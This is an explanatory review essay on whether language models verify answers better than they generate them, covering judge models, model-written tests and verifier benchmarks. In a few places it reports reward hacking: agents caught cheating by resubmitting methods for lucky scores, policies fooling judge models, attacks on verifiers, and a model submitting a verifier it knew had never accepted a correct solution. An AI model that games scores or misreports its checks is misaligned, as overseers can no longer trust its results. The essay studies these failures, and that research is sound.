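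In an experiment with short programs, adding more candidates eventually led to over-optimisation. With 2,048 candidates, the programs selected by a learned verifier that scored surface features gave the right output on only 10% of the test inputs, compared with 83% for those selected by a verifier that ran the programs.

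## Is checking an answer easier for a model than producing one?

Selecting among answers requires a verifier, and in a new domain the most readily available one is the model that wrote them. If a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, it can pick the best of its own attempts without an answer key or an expert, and training can then make such answers more likely. Models have this advantage on many mathematics problems and on short stories, but they have little of it on trivia, and most models tested on research proposals did no better than chance.

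### The argument from search

Producing an answer means finding one good candidate among many, while checking means examining a single candidate. A 4×4 sudoku with ten empty squares has 4¹⁰ possible fillings, just over a million. Checking one takes 12 comparisons, one for each row, column and box. An eleventh empty square would quadruple the number of fillings, but checking one would still take 12 comparisons.

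Complexity theory makes the difference between solving and checking precise. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether a sudoku grid of any size has a solution is one of the hardest problems in NP. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve all such grids in polynomial time, even though an algorithm can check a finished grid in polynomial time.

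This theory is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. It concerns the worst cases, and most puzzles people set are far easier. It assumes an exact verifier, such as a short program, but a language model checking a grid can overlook a repeated digit. And NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory cannot show that checking is easy for other problems.

### When checking is harder

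Some things are easier to make than to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but no one knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

In both examples, the producer can choose an easy case, but the checker has to handle whatever it is given. The usual reply in online debates about delegating work to AI is that the checker can ask for evidence and reject any answer that comes without it. The programmer can supply a proof that the program stops, and the person who multiplied the primes can reveal them. This works well when honest producers can easily supply evidence. However, the checker will reject some correct answers, and is less well protected against a producer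 who wants to deceive, because a flawed program can look simple.

The difficulty of checking a claim also depends on whether it covers one case or every case. Once someone points out a security hole in a program, a tester can confirm it by breaking in through it. But no single demonstration can confirm that a program has no security holes, because that claim covers every possible input. A reviewer has to search the whole program, while an attacker needs to hide only one flaw. A second model can search for holes and report each one for confirmation. When the reports stop, either the program is safe or the second model has reached the limit of its ability, and nobody can tell which from the lack of reports. Writing a verifier, which the next section covers, is also a task where the result has to hold for every possible input.

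If a question has only one right answer, a checker can always solve it independently and compare the results. This takes little more work than solving the question, but it requires the same ability.

### Defining the gap

Theory doesn't settle how well real models check their own work. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this. A model writes many answers to a question, then accepts or rejects each one. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. If the model scores the answers instead, the scores determine how much weight each answer gets.

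Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones:

| | Answers written | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |
| **Share right** | **40%** | **64%** |

The gap is 24 percentage points. For a single question it follows a simple formula, where p is the share of answers that are right:

gap = p × (1 − p) × J ÷ share of answers accepted

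Here J is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5, so the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.24. The gap is positive whenever J is, which means that a model needs only to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. But the same verifier produces very different gaps depending on how good the answers already are:

| Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 points | 14% |
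| 40% | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |

The last column gives a second measure from Song and colleagues, the gap divided by the room left for improvement. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so a gain of 6 points is large.

To measure the gap on a whole benchmark, the researchers filter each question's answers separately and average the results. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model that is right 40% of the time might always answer 40 correctly and always fail the other 60. Its gap would then be zero even with a perfect verifier, because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between. For the same reason, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such questions.

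### Mathematics, trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each one once. It either gave a probability that the answer was correct, reasoned in writing before giving a mark or verdict, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

On two math problem sets, GSM8K and MATH, medium and large models had a positive gap whenever they reasoned before judging. The smallest models had no positive gap with almost every method, even though they could solve some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used to pretrain the model. The plain gap showed no such trend, because stronger models leave fewer mistakes to remove.

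The researchers also had models check each other's answers. This table shows the gap, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models of four sizes on GSM8K, with the checking model reasoning and then giving a mark:

| Size of model writing the answers (parameters) | Checked by 0.5 billion | Checked by 1.5 billion | Checked by 7 billion | Checked by 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
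| 1.5 billion | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7 billion | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72 billion | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Checking always helped more when the checker was larger, and it usually helped less when the model writing the answers was larger. When the smallest model selected among the largest one's answers, the results were worse than with no selection.

On trivia questions from Natural Questions, by contrast, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point of accuracy from filtering, though the largest answered 41.5% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that doesn't know who won an election can't confirm a name any better than it can supply one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found the same.

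Sudoku should have been the clearest success, since it is the textbook case of easy checking. The researchers used 288 puzzles on 4×4 grids:

| Qwen-2 model (parameters) | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy and did nothing for the others. The small models solved so few puzzles that there were few correct answers to select, but the researchers also suspect that these models could not check the answers. Checking a grid takes several steps of careful reasoning, and pretraining data probably contains many worked examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku. The models are old, and the size at which a gap appears has surely changed. Still, the result shows that a check a ten-line program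 does easily can be too hard for a model that reads the grid as text.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

Later work complicates the finding on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, to control exactly what the models had seen. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote 25 facts for each of six topics and trained the models on ten paraphrases of each fact. They then asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one.

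All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. At some stages of training, they judged statements with accuracy well above chance but named almost no answers correctly. In most models, the gap between recognition and recall closed with more training. It reopened when the researchers trained them on unrelated facts, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

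These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas a model that filters its own answers can choose only among those it writes. A model that would recognise "Hoibalbali" but never produces the name cannot select it. Recognising and producing a name also have different baselines, because guessing gets half of yes/no questions right but almost never produces the right name.

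The gap between recognising an answer and recalling it therefore depends on how often the fact appeared in training. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same stages with real data from 2002 to 2024. For obscure or old events, they could neither recall nor recognise the answer. For events with more coverage, they could recognise it but not recall it, and with more coverage still, they could do both. The models reached the last stage earlier for stock prices than for basketball scores, and never fully reached it for winning lottery numbers.

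The models recognized correct answers less reliably after a fact changed. When Davidson and colleagues retrained them with a new answer in place of the old one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. Nothing in the new data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A judge model with this problem would accept outdated answers, and real updates seldom include an explicit retraction.

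Davidson and colleagues distinguish this *factual* gap from a *computational* one, as in sudoku, and an *aesthetic* one, as when readers admire prose they couldn't write. We can't infer much about one kind of gap from evidence about another.

### Checking answers by a stronger model

Most policies improve during training, so a useful verifier has to keep catching their mistakes as they get better. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without reference answers. As mentioned earlier, one judge in this study missed more of the mistakes of stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

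Case studies suggested that this is because weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to see. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from that mistake, so its answer looks sound. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' answers.

The rejection rates above can make filtering much less useful for a strong model than for a weak one. Suppose the weak model is right 40% of the time and the strong one 80%, and the judge accepts every right answer. Filtering would raise the weak model's accuracy to 68%, but the strong model's only to 83%.

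Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering never added more than about 10 points, and GPT-4o judged them little better than a model with 7 billion parameters did.

Judges also failed on hard problems, for a different reason. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which is possible whenever there is one right answer. In 39.1% of the cases where a judge wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution. Even for the more capable judges, the average of their accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong answers levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematics problems. On problems of medium difficulty,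 by contrast, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them.

A fixed verifier thus loses value as the policy improves. A verifier that improves together with the policy may keep its value, since Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew with model size when each model judged its own answers. Both studies used models much weaker than today's frontier models, so it is uncertain which effect is stronger at the frontier.

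### Combining weak verifiers

Several poor verifiers can make a better one if their mistakes differ. In the earlier example, one verifier kept 50 of 100 answers and raised accuracy from 40% to 64%. Suppose a second has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, and the model keeps only answers that both accept. About 26 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain, which raises accuracy to 83% but leaves only 31 answers instead of 50. If the second verifier made exactly the same mistakes as the first, accuracy would stay at 64%.

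Song and colleagues combined different ways of questioning the same model. For one Qwen model, the correlations between its verdicts under three methods were only 0.18 to 0.39, and keeping only the answers that passed every method improved the results for nearly all models. Weaver, a 2025 framework by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, extends this approach by combining many weak verifiers. Zhou and colleagues describe its aim as approaching the performance of a strong verifier.

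Different models can make the same mistakes, which is why the nine judges counted for only about two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi cite one method that models the judges' shared biases and beats majority voting on most benchmarks. The method also resisted two of the content-free responses that fool single judges. Nobody had tested it in reinforcement learning, where a policy can search for mistakes that all the judges share.

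### Judging stories

Readers can prefer one story to another even though fiction has no right answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models can pick out the better of their own stories. A model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with others by the same model. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from. Their win rate rose with the number of stories and was higher for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

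The obvious next step is to use such judgements as a reward, but a fixed rubric soon stopped working. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum while the stories, as judged by GPT-5.2, stopped getting better within a few hundred steps. Motwani and colleagues changed two things:

- **Comparisons instead of marks.** A frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories in each group two at a time on a single criterion. A story's score is the share of the others that it beats. Absolute marks can all drift towards the maximum, but in a comparison one story always has to lose.
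- **Criteria that arrive over time.** Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half.

After 250 steps, for example, there are three criteria, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. If a story beats all its rivals on the newest criterion and a third of them on each of the others, its reward is ½ × 1 + ¼ × ⅓ + ¼ × ⅓, or 0.67. By the time a policy has learned to exploit one criterion, half of the reward depends on a different criterion.

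The method kept improving a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model past 1,000 steps. The table compares it with training on a fixed rubric:

| Model | Win rate against the starting model on FictionBench | Score on the LechMazur writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 77.0 |
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| Criteria added over time | 73.9% | 80.9 |

Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, which is good evidence that a model's own comparisons can teach it to write stories that people like better. This result matters more than the other scores because policies trained against judge models sometimes learn to fool other judge models too. The method's advantage over a fixed rubric is less certain, as it was large on one benchmark and tiny on the other. The method also improved answers on HealthBench by 14.6% over the starting model.

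The method takes the list of criteria as given, so the model did not have to decide what makes a story good. A later section covers whether models can write such lists. The experiments started from a small model with plenty of room to improve, and a frozen copy of it may be unable to distinguish a much better writer's stories by quality.

### Judging research

Two 2026 studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program show how much an external measure can matter. In one, AI agents did research that benchmarks could score, and in the other, models had to judge which research was worth doing.

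In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to manipulative requests, in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further hidden benchmark tested whether the improvements carried over.

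The best method improved the hidden score for all ten behaviours. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the people closed 20%.

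The contest was uneven because only the agents could test an idea, see the score and revise it. Each winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison of skill. The result does show what agents can do with a fast and reasonably trustworthy verifier, even without good judgement about which idea to try first. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to how well they did.

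The verifier had weaknesses too. It rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the test used only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish such a drop from chance. The monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance.

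*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses researchers' judgments instead of an external measure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the benchmark, a model has to pick which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

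Even experts had trouble judging which proposal was better. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time.

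The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%, and there were so few pairs that nearly all of them were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models at general agent work but scored near chance, so general progress has evidently not made models good at this task.

Some of the errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question that prompted them, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals came from the same question. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

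The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research they preferred would have succeeded. A model could therefore score lower for being right when the experts were wrong, although nothing suggests this explains scores near 50%. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing outcomes. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another system then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results.

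The judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. The models that proposed the experiments also chose the best ones, and their first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did. But Kanke could not show that these choices were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written first. These models were better at producing worthwhile ideas than at telling which were best, the reverse of what the argument from search suggests.

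The remedies that work in other domains may not work for research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that hard-to-supervise research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents do the research. Agents share weights, training methods and data, so several can reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement makes it look better supported than it is.

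## Can models write working tests and verification programs?

A model writing a verifier has to decide in advance how to treat every answer a policy might submit, whereas a model picking the better of two stories makes one judgement at a time. Models can write tests and checking programs quickly, but many of these programs reject correct answers, often because the model assumed that one way of doing the task was the only way.

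### The oracle problem

A unit test checks one small part of a program, usually a single function. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 178 publications, divides a test into two parts. The *prefix* supplies the inputs and runs the function, and the *oracle* specifies the expected result. Models are useful for writing prefixes, as EvalPlus showed, but without a reference solution they also have to work out the right outputs, a difficulty software engineers call the *oracle problem*.

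Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and its function says "yes" whenever the year divides by four. That is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400. If the model then reads its own code and writes tests for it, it might produce these three:

| Year | Output the test expects | Right output | Function's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
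| 2023 | No | No | No | Pass |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| 1900 | Yes | No | Yes | Pass |

The third test uses an input on which the function goes wrong, but its expected output is the same wrong answer the function returns. The faulty function passes the test, and a corrected one would fail it. Researchers therefore distinguish *triggering* a fault, which requires only an input on which the program goes wrong, from *detecting* it, which also requires the right expected output.

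Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code first harms the tests a model writes. They collected wrong programs by five mostly small models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept the hardest fault to catch in each task. The models' tests detected 25% of the faults on average when the models saw only the task description, but about 14% when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code.

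When a model was given the description along with the code, its tests detected only about two percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, did not close the gap either. On one benchmark, even deliberately vague descriptions alone led to better tests than descriptions accompanied by the code. Tests based on the description often triggered fewer faults but still detected more, which suggests that their advantage came from the expected outputs.

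A developer can avoid part of the problem by having the model write the tests before the code, or in a fresh session. Tests written this way still missed three-quarters of these faults, but the researchers had excluded the faults that were easy to detect.

### Letting programs and tests check each other

An early way to choose among generated programs without known correct outputs was to look for agreement between programs and tests. *CodeT*, which Microsoft researchers published in 2022, has a model write many programs for a task and, separately, many tests, and nobody checks the programs or the tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

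Here is how that might work with ten leap-year programs and ten tests:

| Programs in the group | If the model usually remembers the century rule | If it usually forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the century rule | 6 programs × 9 tests = 54 | 2 programs × 7 tests = 14 |
| Check only division by four | 4 programs × 7 tests = 28 | 8 programs × 9 tests = 72 |

In the first case, CodeT picks a correct program even though one of the tests is wrong. Correct programs all behave alike, while incorrect ones tend to fail in different ways, so a large group of programs that behave alike and pass many tests is probably right. In the second case, most of the programs and several of the tests contain the same mistake, so their agreement makes the wrong answer look more likely to be right. Votes among judge models fail for the same reason.

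### Why the published results disagree

Recent studies of model-written tests seem to contradict each other. Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, found that a model's tests caught four times as many real bugs as human tests did. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found that model-written tests missed about 99% of hard faults. Rajan, who also studied how easily wrong patches pass SWE-bench's tests, found that most of the tests a model wrote to catch such patches were themselves defective. The models had different information, and the researchers counted different things:

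| Study | What the model had to work with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vathana and colleagues | The bug's description, the fix and the code around it | Caught 69% of 29 bugs, against 17.2% for existing human tests |
| Hamidi and colleagues | Code containing the fault | Caught 1–2% of faults |
| Hamidi and colleagues | The task description and inputs already known to trigger the fault | Caught 28.6% of faults in the best case |
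| Rajan | A wrong patch to catch | 61.9% of tests rejected the correct fix |

Vathana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write tests and counted a bug as caught if the test failed on the buggy version of the program and passed on the fixed one. The model could see the fix, which showed what the program should have done and so largely solved the oracle problem. The human tests were written before the bug was known or were unrelated to it. A fairer comparison would be with the test a developer adds while fixing a bug. SWE-bench keeps only tasks where such a test catches the bug, so developers' tests would score 100% on it.

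The 69% therefore shows that a model can often turn a known fix into a test that catches the bug if it returns, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can find unknown faults. The study also suggests that the share of code lines a test suite runs, a common measure of test quality, can be a poor guide to how many bugs the suite catches. The model's tests ran 88.5% of the lines and the human tests ran 84.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference, yet one set caught four times as many bugs as the other.

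Hamidi and colleagues used faults that were much harder to detect. Five models wrote 233,300 programs, of which about 74,000 were wrong. The researchers dropped every fault that at least a quarter of their tests could reveal, then kept the hardest one for each task and model, which left 6,066. On average, the model-written test suites triggered 32–39% of these faults but detected only 1–2%. Most of the loss came from the oracle, because the tests often reached the fault but specified the wrong expected result.

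This is far below the 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues found, possibly because Hamidi's team used a test generator that runs each new test and sends any errors back to the model to correct. If a test fails because the program is faulty, the model may change the test until the faulty program passes. Konstantinou's team had changed the generator so that it repaired only tests that would not compile.

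Hamidi's team then hid the code and had a model write new expected outputs from the task description. This raised fault detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, detection rose from 1% to 28.6% on tests whose inputs already triggered the fault.

Models also get expected outputs wrong when the code is correct. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) evaluated tests that models from 2024 wrote for six open-source Java projects. About 20% of the tests did not compile and almost 43% did not pass. The projects were working software, so most of the failures were probably mistakes in the tests.

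### Discarding the bad tests

Rajan's 61.9% is the rate of the opposite error, in which tests reject correct work. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests to catch wrong patches that the official tests had let through. Rajan ran them on the developer's real fix. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the fix. The bugs Rajan examined in these tests were mundane, such as importing code from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of the documented behavior.

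A test that accepts the real fix may also accept an incorrect patch. Rajan had a judge model predict whether each test would block the patch it was meant to catch, then ran the tests. Of the 61 "blocks" verdicts that could be checked this way, 31 were correct. In one version of the experiment, the judge model classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

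These failures matter much less if a program can discard the bad tests. The program needs only one known good answer and one known bad answer, and it keeps a test only if the good answer passes and the bad one fails. With that filter, Rajan's system produced a working test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith. Rajan also cites a system in which models repeatedly attack a verifier and repair it. That system cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench's verifiers from 69.9% to 12.1%.

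The filter depends on a trusted solution, which existing benchmarks have. In a new domain, a model may have to write the verifier from the task description alone.

### VerifierBench

*VerifierBench*, released by Yin and colleagues in October 2026, tests this harder situation. An agent gets the instructions and software that someone solving the task would get, but not the reference solution or the official verifier. It has 90 minutes to write a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any proposed solution. It can write its own solutions to test the program.

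The researchers then ran each program on the labelled test answers for the 222 tasks that had survived the audit. The agent had seen none of these 4,993 answers, of which 1,566 are valid. A program earns nothing on any solution for which it crashes or gives no verdict. The score is:

score = % of valid solutions accepted + % of invalid solutions rejected − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100. One that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and so, on average, does one that guesses. All 19 models used the same *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. These are the top four models and the lowest scorer:

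| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

In VerifierBench, verifiers written by 19 models rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. Gupta and Joshi had already concluded that tests written by models err mostly by rejecting valid solutions, but they relied on Rajan's 61.9% figure, which came from a single model. VerifierBench found the same tendency in models from several companies.

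The harness made a large difference. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, Opus 4.8 scored 66.2, the best result of the 36 combinations tested. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score halved to 26.2. The harnesses also differed in their prompts and reasoning settings, and each model wrote only one scored verifier per task, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

The type of task mattered even more:

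| Type of task | What the verifier has to check | Valid solutions accepted, average | Invalid solutions rejected, average | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (95 tasks) | Which software functions the agent called, and with what values | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| State (80 tasks) | What the agent did in simulated software, such as a bank's or a shop's, and the result | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
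| Code (47 tasks) | Whether a patch fixes a bug from SWE-bench Verified | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

Every model's verifiers accepted fewer than half of the valid solutions to state tasks, the type closest to the office work that companies are now building training environments for.

On code tasks, verifiers written by 17 of the 19 models accepted no deliberate attacks. However, GPT-5.1's verifiers also rejected every valid patch, so their resistance to attacks doesn't show that they could tell good patches from bad ones. Verifiers that accepted most valid solutions were easier to attack. On tool-call tasks, GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 17.1% of attacks and Opus 4.8's accepted 31.1%. This is avoidable, since GPT-5.6 Sol's tool-call verifiers accepted 86.5% of valid solutions and only 1.8% of attacks.

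### A missing query

In one VerifierBench task, an agent working for a simulated bank has to submit a customer's card application and record a closure reason. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations, so that any unrelated change to the bank's records would fail. The list left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes, even though the query changes nothing and was in the task's public list of tools. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them without checking whether the agent had completed the task.

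While writing the verifier, the model had made up a solution to test it on. That solution did not use the query either, so it could not have exposed the gap. The test then failed because the model had used up its 20 allowed runs of the bank's software. The model acknowledged that no correct solution had passed the verifier, but submitted it anyway.

A task from Django, the web framework, shows that a successful self-test can be just as misleading. GPT-6 Astra's verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the task doesn't forbid this and the reference fix changes such a file. When the model tested its verifier, the verifier correctly accepted the model's own correct patch, which edited `query.py`, and rejected a wrong patch and an empty one. It then rejected all four valid patches in the hidden set.

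This kind of error shows up only when the verifier is tested on a correct solution that does something the verifier forbids but the task allows. Testing more invalid solutions would not have revealed it, because a bad patch that edits `__init__.py` should be rejected anyway, even if the verifier rejects it for the wrong reason. Under different settings, the same model wrote three other verifiers for this task that did not forbid editing `__init__.py`. They accepted all four valid patches and still rejected all ten invalid ones.

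Yin and colleagues traced failures like these in 16 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers. In eight, the self-tests used only solutions that the mistaken rule happened to allow. In the other eight, including the bank example, no correct solution ever passed during testing. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common each kind is. Some mistakes were very small. A verifier for a shop's orders identified office items using a keyword list that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and rejected every valid solution.

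Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high did not fix the problem. Its overall score rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in another. In the first harness, the model used up its allowance of test runs on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks at high effort, compared with four at low effort. On the bank and shop tasks, it had usually done so before writing any of the verifier, so it had no runs left to test the result.

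Sometimes the model has to solve the task before it can write the verifier. For one shop task, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code carried out the correct exchange and recorded the resulting state of the shop's software. Its verifier compared solutions with that state and judged all 17 hidden cases correctly. In the standard harness, the same model never completed the exchange. It instead reasoned about what the result should be, and its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. Checking may be easier than solving once a good verifier exists, but a model that cannot solve a task may be unable to build that verifier.

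### What a score of 62 means for training

VerifierBench's score is J, which combines the two error rates, multiplied by 100. For GPT-6 Astra, with a missing verdict counted as an error:

100 − 32.6 − 5.4 = 62.0, or 62.1 before rounding

VerifierBench has a separate verifier for each task, and most of them are either very good or useless. The theory of random errors therefore doesn't describe them well, because it assumes that each verifier makes scattered mistakes. In that theory, a J of 0.62 means that a policy learns more slowly than with a perfect verifier but still improves.

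Yin and colleagues looked at this in a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, written under four combinations of harness and reasoning effort. In each, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every solution, valid or not, and these verifiers caused at least 93% of all the false rejections. One of the four combinations looked like this:

| Valid solutions the verifier accepted | Tasks |
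|---|---|
| All | 123 |
| Some | 23 |
| None | 76 |

Of the 76 verifiers in the last row, 75 rejected everything. The other rejected every valid solution and accepted an invalid one, so a model trained with it would learn the wrong behaviour.

A policy learns nothing from a verifier that rejects everything, so the developer wastes computing power but does not damage the model. The average score for this combination was 59.0. Since 75 verifiers scored zero, the other 147 must have averaged about 89, which corresponds to a J of 0.89. The same calculation gives about 87 under the other three settings. A policy training on all 222 tasks would therefore learn nothing from a third of them and learn at close to full speed from the rest.

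This is much better than a J of 0.6 on every task, because a developer can find the useless verifiers with just one trusted solution per task. If a verifier rejects that solution, the developer can repair the verifier or drop the task. Without a trusted solution, the developer can't tell whether the verifier rejects everything or the task is too hard for the policy.

Dropping tasks also changes what the model learns. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 92.8% of valid solutions to tool-call tasks but only 31.0% of those to state tasks, so most of the useless verifiers probably belong to state tasks. The remaining training set would contain plenty of function calls but little of the business software work that developers most want to add.

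The estimate of 0.87–0.89 may also be too high. A task has only seven valid solutions on average, and more than half of the alternatives to the reference solution differ from it only cosmetically. The set of attacks is also fixed, whereas a policy in training would keep searching for new ones.

### Checkers and specifications for code

VerifierBench requires a separate verifier for each task. A verifier that worked on many programs, such as a *static-analysis checker*, would save far more effort. This kind of checker reads source code without running it and reports a particular type of mistake, such as using untrusted text in a database command without cleaning it first. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write these checkers, using 300 tasks based on 297 publicly recorded security flaws in 167 software projects.

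In each task, the agent gets a description of the flaw, the project's code and the outline of a checker to complete. The main test is whether the checker reports the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. The benchmark also measures whether the checker locates the flaw correctly and how many false alarms it raises. After trying 21 combinations of models and harnesses, He and colleagues concluded that agents still struggle to write reliable, reusable checkers.

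*CodeSpecBench* (2026) tests models on writing specifications as short Python functions. A *precondition* defines which inputs are allowed, and a *postcondition* defines what must be true of the output. As with the Dafny specifications described earlier, a postcondition that is too loose accepts programs that don't do the task. *CodeSpecBench* therefore scores specifications for both correctness (allowing the right behaviour) and completeness (ruling out the wrong behaviour).

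The 15 models in the study did significantly worse at writing specifications than at writing the code itself, and their results dropped sharply when the code belonged to a large project instead of a single function. A specification has to accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one, while a program only has to work in one way.

### Learning from labelled answers

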